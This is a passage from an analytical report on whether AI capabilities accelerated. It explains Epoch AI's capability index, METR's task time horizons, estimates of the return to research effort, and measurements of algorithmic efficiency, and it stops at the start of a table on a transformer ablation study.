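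No single benchmark from these years can show whether progress sped up over the whole boom. The two composite scales that analysts now rely on also start too late. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and the longest version of Epoch AI's ECI begins with models from December 2021. Both miss the break in training compute around 2010, which would have been the best test of the three views. Only longer composites, such as Douglas and Verstyuk's ASOTA index, can cover it.

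### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

The ECI rests on item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human examinations that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model with ability θ should score

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

on a test of difficulty b. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope a says how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

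Suppose there are two tests and three models, and only model B has taken both. Model A scored 50% on the easy test. Model B scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Model C scored 73% on the hard test. For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0.

A scored 50%, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, which is 0. A score of 88% means an ability 2 units above the difficulty, so B's ability is 2. B's 27% on the hard test puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's 73% on the hard test puts it 1 unit above, so C's ability is 4. This places A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

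Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If A and C were those two models, each unit would be worth 5 points and B would score 140. The formula also predicts that C would get 98% on the easy test, where the step from A to B adds 38 percentage points and the equal step from B to C adds 10.

With hundreds of scores, no set of abilities, difficulties and slopes fits them all exactly, so a computer searches for the set that fits best. Tests that separate models well count for more. Adding new results can shift old scores slightly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 points in one of Epoch AI's datasets and 153.1 in a later one.

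Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that the S-curve is the right shape. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular test, and they choose which results to publish. To counter selective publication, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

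### How METR measures task length

To measure the length of a task, METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to do it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is one hour. The 170 tasks in the original suite include picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster (eight hours).

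AI agents then attempt each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit an S-curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the slope and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Those rates are equally far from 50% on the S-curve, so the horizon is halfway between 12 and 300 minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is 60 minutes. Suppose the next model has the same slope and a two-hour horizon. Its success rate on one-hour tasks is about 64%, up from 50%, so doubling the time horizon can raise the success rate on a given set of tasks by only 14 percentage points.

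A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on each one varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, and the people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelance contractor would be.

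The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a curve that only had to rise. Their curve is close to the formula's straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

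This affects how we date any acceleration, because the frontier crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about four minutes, and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at about 39 minutes. Some of the growth in 2024 was easy, but the later growth was harder because it started from tasks longer than half an hour.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons of individual models. METR (2026) notes that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that the choice of tasks often adds an uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series in several ways that allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than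 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the best ECI score rose from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting line with one bend rises 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that. The fit uses 17 points, because only 17 of the 149 models set a record.

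The uncertainty is large. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1, and the bend could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The researchers also resampled their data 2,000 times. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and about 80% on another, even though both criteria penalise its extra flexibility. The first slope depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI itself treats with caution.

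METR's series also sped up, and the same kind of fit gives a 40% acceleration in October 2024. In the original 2025 paper, the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019, and the last model was already above the trend. METR (2026) published a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many that take a person eight hours or more. On the new suite, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than that.

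The new tasks account for part of the speed-up. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. More than half of the tasks in the new suite were new or revised. With them, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. Both suites show faster growth since 2024, but the size of the change depends on which tasks METR included.

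| Series | Models released | Pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, single line with a bend | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | Epoch AI |
| ECI, single line with a bend | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points a year | Epoch AI |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year | Epoch AI |
| ECI, reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points a year | Epoch AI |
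| Time horizon, version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 196 days | METR |
| Time horizon, version 1.1 | since 2023 | doubles every 131 days | METR |
| Time horizon, version 1.1 | since 2024 | doubles every 89 days | METR |

The two middle rows come from an Epoch AI analysis of data from September 2026. It separates reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, from the models that came before them. The slope for the older type is 6 points a year rather than 8.3, probably because this line starts with GPT-4 and so leaves out the steep climb before it. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line began nearly 5 points above the other. On this reading, capability jumped once, by about nine months of progress at the old pace, and then rose more than twice as fast as before.

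When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. That ratio isn't stable. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 24 points, while the time horizon on METR's newer task suite rose from 3.5 minutes to 320. That is six and a half doublings, or less than 4 points per doubling.

### Testing eight curves on four measures

A line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, and a more flexible curve will fit even better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted the capabilities of models not used to fit it.

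The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line. The others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, several smooth curves that bend upward, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

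For each measure, the researchers fitted all eight curves to only the early models and recorded how far each curve missed later scores. Then they added the next model and did it again. They decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after the data used in each fit ended. They also prepared the data in four ways. One fills in values between record-setting releases so that a lab doesn't seem to progress faster merely by releasing models more often.

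Progress since 2023 sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well. The data therefore don't show whether the pace rose once and then held steady or is still rising, and these possibilities lead to very different forecasts. The separate lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers chose where to split the data already knowing that reasoning models had turned out to matter.

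WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their recent training on those conditions. It is also possible that the roughly one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models was too little data to detect a change reliably.

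The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately worked on both, and computers can check the answers, so both suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where success is harder to check. This seriously limits what the measures show about progress toward AGI, which would have to do those tasks too. The cause of the acceleration is disputed.

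### The newest readings

The ECI frontier was still close to its trend in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, and by mid-August no model had beaten the record, although the trend line had reached 164.5. This two-point gap is well within the normal scatter. Extending the line gives about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model.

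The index is getting harder to keep accurate at the top, because tests on which the best models score near 100% can't be used to rank them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

METR ran into the same problem earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months before. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Very few tasks in the suite were long enough to be difficult for it, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements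 above 16 hours were unreliable.

A new edition followed in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on new tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's warning, although a first measurement can't show how fast judgment is improving.

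### Output beside inputs

Measured in minutes of task length, capability grew faster than the inputs. METR's estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a 91-fold increase in 2.7 years. Over the same period, training compute growing fivefold a year would have risen about 77-fold, and research effort tripling each year about 19-fold. But minutes are an arbitrary unit for capability. If METR had reported the square root of the time, the increase would have been less than tenfold, and capability would seem to have grown more slowly than the inputs.

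It is more useful to compare the pace of progress with the level of effort, because the three views disagree about the pace. The midpoint of Epoch AI's slow period is about February 2023, and that of its fast period is about February 2025. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it grew ninefold between those dates. Under the strict fixed-rate view, the pace should also have grown ninefold, to about 75 ECI points a year, but it was actually 15.5.

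The calendar view predicts no acceleration. The harder-ideas view predicts acceleration only if the growth of effort sped up, and the input data from these years show little sign of that. So the fixed-rate view predicts far too much acceleration, and the other two, in their simplest form, predict too little.

An intermediate λ would fit. If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0) and the extra effort caused the whole speed-up, λ would be about 0.28, so doubling research effort would make progress about 20% faster. This estimate is rough because the ECI measures capability, which also rises when labs pay for bigger training runs, and because the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes is consistent with any λ between about 0.1 and 0.5. On WeirdML the pace did not change, so the same calculation would give a λ of zero.

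## What long time series say about the return to research effort

The comparison of ECI slopes gave an exponent λ of about 0.28, but it used only two growth rates and two dates. Other researchers have fitted much longer series, some covering five decades. Most estimate the return to research, λ/β, because steady growth in effort and output reveals only the ratio of the two exponents.

### Progress per researcher

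Much of this work builds on a method from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For the US economy, it estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers.

Moore's law is a well-known case of falling research productivity. According to a summary in Asterisk magazine, chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of the main US crops grew 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity now grows more slowly than it did then.

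These figures are strong evidence against the fixed-rate view, on which 18 times as many researchers should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. They don't help choose between the harder-ideas view and the calendar view, because both are compatible with steady growth while effort rises.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a research team of constant size adds one bushel per acre to crop yields every year. That is 1% growth at a yield of 100 bushels and 0.5% at 200, so the method would show that the team's productivity had halved. On the harder-ideas view with λ and β both equal to 1, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount every year, as this one does.

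Some economists think the method measures the wrong thing. According to Asterisk, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) found that the average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977. That increase is within the noise, but the ratio clearly has not collapsed. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, had tripled per dollar. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms still find ideas as easily as before and that markets have become worse at spreading them. This objection has less force for AI, where a benchmark score measures a model before anyone has to sell it. Guzey and Rischel (2021), cited in an OECD chapter, argue that most technological progress comes from new categories of technology, which studies of existing ones miss. This objection does apply to AI, since a set of image-recognition benchmarks would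 miss the arrival of chatbots.

### Larger teams and longer reference lists

One possible reason ideas get harder to find is that each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. If it is growing, we would expect researchers to specialise more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work.

AI papers show the last two of these. In 5,186 papers from 12 long-running AI journals, the average numbers of authors and references both rose between the early 1980s and 2023. Both rose faster than in the journals in a set of 1,422 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards. Mathematics and economics papers show similar trends.

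This is weak evidence that AI ideas are getting harder to find, because several other things could produce the same pattern. Doctoral students may feel pressure to have their names on more papers, and joining a colleague's project is an easy way to do that. Journals may now expect longer reference lists. Senior researchers, who collaborate more, may write a larger share of papers than they used to. A better test would look only at first-time authors and their age, as studies of mathematicians and economists have done, but the AI data do not include ages. In the preprints, teams may be large because large training runs need many engineers, however hard the ideas are.

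Growing team size is one reason to measure research effort by counting distinct authors rather than papers. If the average team doubles in size over 20 years, the number of authorships grows about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than the number of papers. The number of distinct authors also grows faster than the number of papers, unless each person signs more papers.

### Whether the data can show that effort matters

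Bloom's method assumes a value for λ. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both λ and β from the data, and their results show how much data this takes. They added random shocks to the Jones equation and searched for the exponents that made the observed history most likely. This kind of method can also test whether effort has any effect, by comparing the best overall fit with the best fit when λ is zero.

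They first reanalysed Bloom's series for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. It measures research output as total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15%, so dividing the growth rates gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimated about 0.32, assuming λ is 1. The new fit gave 0.25.

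The estimates of the separate exponents, however, were nearly useless, because research effort and productivity rose so closely together that their correlation was 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that a correlation of ρ shrinks the useful sample for separating λ from β by a factor of 1 − ρ², which is about 0.05 here, so 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. The estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. If research effort had no effect on productivity, a model that included an effect would still fit this much better than one without it about 13% of the time by chance. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

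Computer chess provided clearer evidence. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test each proposed change by playing versions of the program against each other. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of these tests per day, and converted the program's rating gains since 2013 into an equivalent reduction in computing power. Testing activity fluctuated a lot, so its correlation with efficiency was much weaker than in the American data.

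They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with small standard errors, and the return to research at 0.83. If effort had no effect, evidence this strong for one would appear only about 0.4% of the time. When they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, it assigned the remaining 20% a probability about 16 times higher than the no-effect model did, which they call only a slight advantage. They also warn that contributors may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, in which case part of the apparent effect of effort on progress is really an effect of progress on effort. They looked for something that changed the number of tests for reasons unrelated to progress and didn't find it.

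A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests speeds progress up by about 31%. Older studies of research in general, most of them based on patents, tend to find a similar effect. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. The listed studies disagree widely about β, with some implying that ideas get much harder to find as knowledge accumulates and others that they get easier. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pool many such studies. On average, these find a weak drag from past discoveries and a fairly strong one from researchers duplicating each other's work.

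The chess case also shows that simple division can overstate the return to research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23% a year, and dividing the two gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The division is valid only on a steady growth path, and Stockfish was probably not on one. At the fitted return, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. According to the fitted model, Stockfish was still using up easy improvements, and its progress should have been slowing. Deep learning was also a young field in 2012, so simple division may overstate its return for the same reason.

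For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth rate each, which isn't enough to determine three unknown quantities. They therefore started from a wide range of possible returns, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and used each growth rate to narrow it. They measured effort by counting how many different people had written papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted return | Uncertainty |
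|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 1.41% a year | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is above zero |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
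| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All the figures come from Erdil and colleagues, and the intervals in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability. The fitted returns in those rows are fairly close to the simple ratios, as expected when each field supplies a single number. The figures are also less certain than the intervals suggest. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic-puzzle solvers was inferred by combining a finding that software contributed at least as much to progress as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law.

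The computer vision row covers the boom, so its weaknesses matter most here. A return of 1.45 and efficiency that doubles every nine months imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. Erdil and colleagues counted only people who had written papers that a database labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". In 2012 very few papers had both labels. A researcher who had worked on image recognition for 20 years and switched to neural networks in 2014 entered the count as new effort. If the number of people working on computer vision by any method grew only 20% a year, the same calculation would give a return of about 5.

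### Five decades of output from two inputs

Douglas and Verstyuk took a different approach. They asked whether one simple formula with almost nothing left to adjust could reproduce the output of AI research since the 1970s. The formula is a Cobb–Douglas production function, the standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is research output, K is computing power and L is labour. A is a constant for the general productivity of research, not the algorithmic efficiency of the Jones equation.

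To build K, they divided each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing power, added the result to the existing stock and subtracted what had worn out. K doubles roughly every two years, almost entirely because prices fall. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working in the United States. Both measures are much too broad, but that doesn't matter if AI's share of each stays constant, because a constant share only changes the value of A.

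Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponent 0.2 on shares of income, not on the history of AI. In a competitive industry that uses its inputs sensibly, each input's exponent equals its share of income. In 2017, pay accounted for about 80% of the value added by American companies that sell scientific research and development. Douglas and Verstyuk assigned the remaining 20% to computing power. They accept that this is probably too high, since the 20% also covers other things such as energy. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives 0.45.

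They compared the formula with six measures of output. Two are the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents. Three are record results on particular tasks: predicting the next word in a standard text collection, classifying ImageNet photographs, and playing chess. The sixth is their own index, the Aggregate State of the Art in Machine Learning (ASOTA).

ASOTA works like a stock market index, with daily changes that compound. It draws on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code, a public database of results. Suppose researchers break two records in one day, one by 10% on a benchmark with 30 earlier results and the other by 2% on a benchmark with 10. The average improvement, weighted by the number of results, is 8%. If researchers introduced 200 new benchmarks in the past year, the two records equal 1% of that number, so the index rises by 1% of 8%, or 0.08%.

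The index can add new benchmarks for as long as researchers create them, so it can keep measuring progress after models reach the top score on older ones. But it depends on the unit used. If a model raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the index records an improvement of 5.6%. If the results are given as error rates instead, the same change is a fall from 10% to 5%, and the index records 50%. The same record-breaking results also raise the index twice as much in a year when researchers introduce half as many benchmarks.

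Chess presents the same difficulty. Douglas and Verstyuk convert ratings so that 100 extra points raise output by 28%, while Erdil and colleagues use a conversion for Stockfish in which 100 points double efficiency. Neither conversion is wrong, but the growth rate of chess progress, and any return calculated from it, differs by a factor of about 2.8 between them.

The formula explains 93% of the variation in the logarithm of patents and 88% for papers. For the benchmarks and ASOTA it explains 66% to 79%, with only 9 to 22 observations each. These fits are less impressive than they sound, because there is only one observation per decade before 2000 and almost any smooth curve with about the right slope will fit a smoothly growing series. Douglas and Verstyuk show that their formula fits much better than a doubling every two years, but nobody proposes that as an alternative. A constant growth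 rate of 7% a year would presumably fit the paper counts just as well.

The formula also assumes that the return to research is 1. Its output depends only on current inputs, so a given amount of effort always produces the same number of new ideas, no matter how many have already been found. This is the Jones equation with λ and β both equal to 1.

### From a two-year doubling to a ten-year doubling

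Papers and patents double about every ten years over the long run, and computing power every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference by an exponent of 0.2 on computing power. Over ten years computing power doubles five times, a 32-fold increase, and 32 to the power 0.2 is 2, so papers and patents double once.

Computing power already accounts for the whole doubling of output every ten years in this calculation, and labour has a much larger exponent than computing power. If the number of researchers grew only 3% a year, it would rise 34% in ten years and raise output by another 27%. Output would then double about every seven and a half years. At 5% a year, it would double in less than six and a half. Over five decades, output would grow about 100-fold if it doubled every seven and a half years, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every ten. The explanation therefore works only if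 the number of researchers hardly grew or their productivity fell.

Douglas and Verstyuk show that labour in the computing occupations grew faster than employment in general, although much more slowly after 2000 than before. Their full formula, which includes labour, also seems too steep for papers and patents, which mostly lie above its curve in the early decades and below it in the last one. One possible reason they mention is that capital's share of income may have been lower in the past, in which case 0.2 would overstate what computing power contributed then.

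With these exponents, Moore's law could have driven most of the progress even though researchers were the more valuable input. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. But computing power doubled five times a decade, while the number of researchers doubled perhaps once in a generation. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that AI needs more highly skilled people, especially if chips stop getting cheaper so fast.

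These exponents, however, compare equal percentage increases, not equal spending. They came from income shares of 80% and 20%, so 1% more labour yields four times as much progress as 1% more computing power but also costs four times as much. An extra dollar then buys the same amount of progress either way, so the high exponent on labour is no reason for a lab to move money from chips to people. It does imply that if the price of computing power stopped falling, a modest increase in the number of researchers would keep growth at the old pace. An extra 9% more researchers a year would replace a doubling of computing power every two years.

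### The faster growth since 2012

Since 2012, patents have doubled every two and a half to three years instead of every ten, and ASOTA and the other benchmark measures have grown about as fast. Something in the formula must have changed, and Douglas and Verstyuk suspect it was AI's share of all computing, which they had held constant.

They point to Nvidia, whose chips most AI researchers use. Its revenue was equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, output would rise by a factor of 1.4 under the formula (6 to the power 0.2). Ordinary growth in computing power over those 12 years gives another factor of 2.3, for a total of about 3.3. Output that doubles every two and a half to three years would have grown between 16-fold and 28-fold. So the rising share, measured this way, explains only a small part of the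 acceleration. It is also a one-time gain, since output would only double even if AI went from 3% of all computing to 100%.

Training compute gives a much better match. It doubled every six months after 2010, which with an exponent of 0.2 implies that output doubled every two and a half years. Douglas and Verstyuk note that compute growth of this kind would improve the fit for every measure except papers. On this reading, the boom sped up AI because developers used much more computing power, as the harder-ideas view would predict. But growth in the largest training run may not reflect growth in the whole field's computing power, since a lab can make its biggest run ten times bigger by cancelling smaller ones.

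A higher exponent could also account for the faster growth, without any change in the amount of computing power. In the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model, and the other two thirds or so is mostly computing. By the same income-share reasoning, the exponent on computing power would then be about 0.67, and a two-year doubling in compute would double output every three years. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* gives some independent support for a higher exponent. It reports estimates from two computer vision tasks which show that deep learning research depends notably more on capital than American science and engineering do in general.

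Each change is enough by itself. If both were true, output would double every nine months, far faster than any of these benchmark series. Including the labour that joined the boom would raise the predicted rate further. At least one assumption must be wrong, and the data can't show which, because any of several exponents will fit if the analyst can also choose the compute series. This is the strongest reason not to treat 0.2 as a measured fact about AI research.

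### A return of about one

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Of the estimates, this one applies most directly to today's frontier labs.

The growth rate of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns from text. For effort, Cunningham and colleagues use the upper end of the range for staff growth at the labs, two- to threefold a year. For experimental compute, they use the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, because no lab publishes its figure. They leave out the computing power that labs use to run AI agents on research tasks, for which they have no spending data. The result therefore comes from several round numbers, two of which are stand-ins.

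Dividing the growth rates also assumes a steady path. Cunningham and colleagues think the smooth record up to 2024 makes this a reasonable benchmark, and they don't expect it to last if AI speeds up its own development. One can work out how much error a departure from the steady path causes. Rearranging the growth equation from the start of the report gives

λ/β = g_A/g_R + (1/(β·g_R)) · d(ln g_A)/dt

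The first term is the simple ratio, and the second is a correction that is positive when progress is speeding up and negative when it is slowing down. In the chess data, the correction is about −1.6, which brings the ratio of 2.4 down to the fitted return of 0.83.

For frontier AI, the correction would probably have the opposite sign. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the ECI's pace rose by a factor of 1.85. If growth in algorithmic efficiency sped up by the same factor and effort tripled each year, the return would be about 1.3 with β = 1 and about 1.6 with β = 0.5. But part of the ECI's faster rise may come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, and should be excluded.

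Leaving out AI agents pushes the estimate the other way. OpenAI reported that internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute, which is a 10,000-fold annual rate. If agents made up only 5% of a lab's research spending and grew at that rate, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The return would then be 0.73, unless efficiency growth sped up too. Agent use can't grow that fast for long, and Cunningham and colleagues think that agents' share of spending is probably still low. But the growth so far means that a ratio calculated from data up to 2024 can't simply be applied to 2026.

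The largest uncertainty is in the growth rate of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a finished model. With effort tripling every year, the lowest estimate gives a return to research of 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1.

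## What rerunning algorithms at different scales shows

Estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency vary widely, largely because labs improve their algorithms and enlarge their training runs at the same time. Some analysts try to separate the two effects by rerunning old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Others gather the results of many published models, estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

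### A fixed target for image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), working at OpenAI, measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the performance of their version of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from standard open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy.

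By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over those seven years. Most of EfficientNet's gain came from learning in 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass also took half as many operations.

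The result depends on how the networks are trained. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold. AlexNet improved almost not at all in the last 28 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping earlier would have reduced the total measured gain to 30-fold.

A fixed target also measures only how much less compute it takes to match an old result. Every later network that set an efficiency record did so with a smaller training run than AlexNet's, so the comparison doesn't show how much the newer designs help in a very large run.

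### The unexplained remainder in language models

Rerunning every important language model at modern scale would be extremely expensive, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share of improvement that added compute did not explain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had developed the method for ImageNet, where it found that algorithms and compute were about equally important.

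The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

error = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the amount of training text. The constants a, b, p and q describe how fast the error falls as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues also assumed that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, then found the constants that best fitted about 230 models.

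Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two yearly factors multiply. For instance, if better methods doubled a model's effective size every two years and its effective data every year, effective compute would grow eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months.

Ho and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14 months. This means algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three. Between 2014 and 2023, that growth compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while the physical compute in the largest runs grew about a millionfold.

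The 22,000 figure is a projection. The data show no gain as large as 10,000, and Ho and colleagues warned that some methods might help only at large scale. The formula also assumes the calendar view, because it has algorithms improve only with the date. It therefore can't distinguish progress that researchers caused from progress that would have happened anyway.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting it differ before and after a cutoff year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was usually marginal except with the 2017 cutoff. If the pace were proportional to the number of researchers, as the strict fixed-rate view holds, the research boom should have produced a large speedup. The test could easily have missed a moderate speedup.

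Another problem is that the formula assumes all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date. It calculates the growth rate by dividing the effect of time by the effect of more data or a larger model, so if a comparison between labs understates the effect of extra data, the growth rate comes out too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the estimated effect of data with experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. Whitfill's first guess was that the growth rate is about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would double every six years instead of every eight months.

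### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Transformers, which have dominated language modelling since soon after their invention in 2017, process all the words of a passage at once and relate each word directly to the others. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

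| Newer component | Older component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
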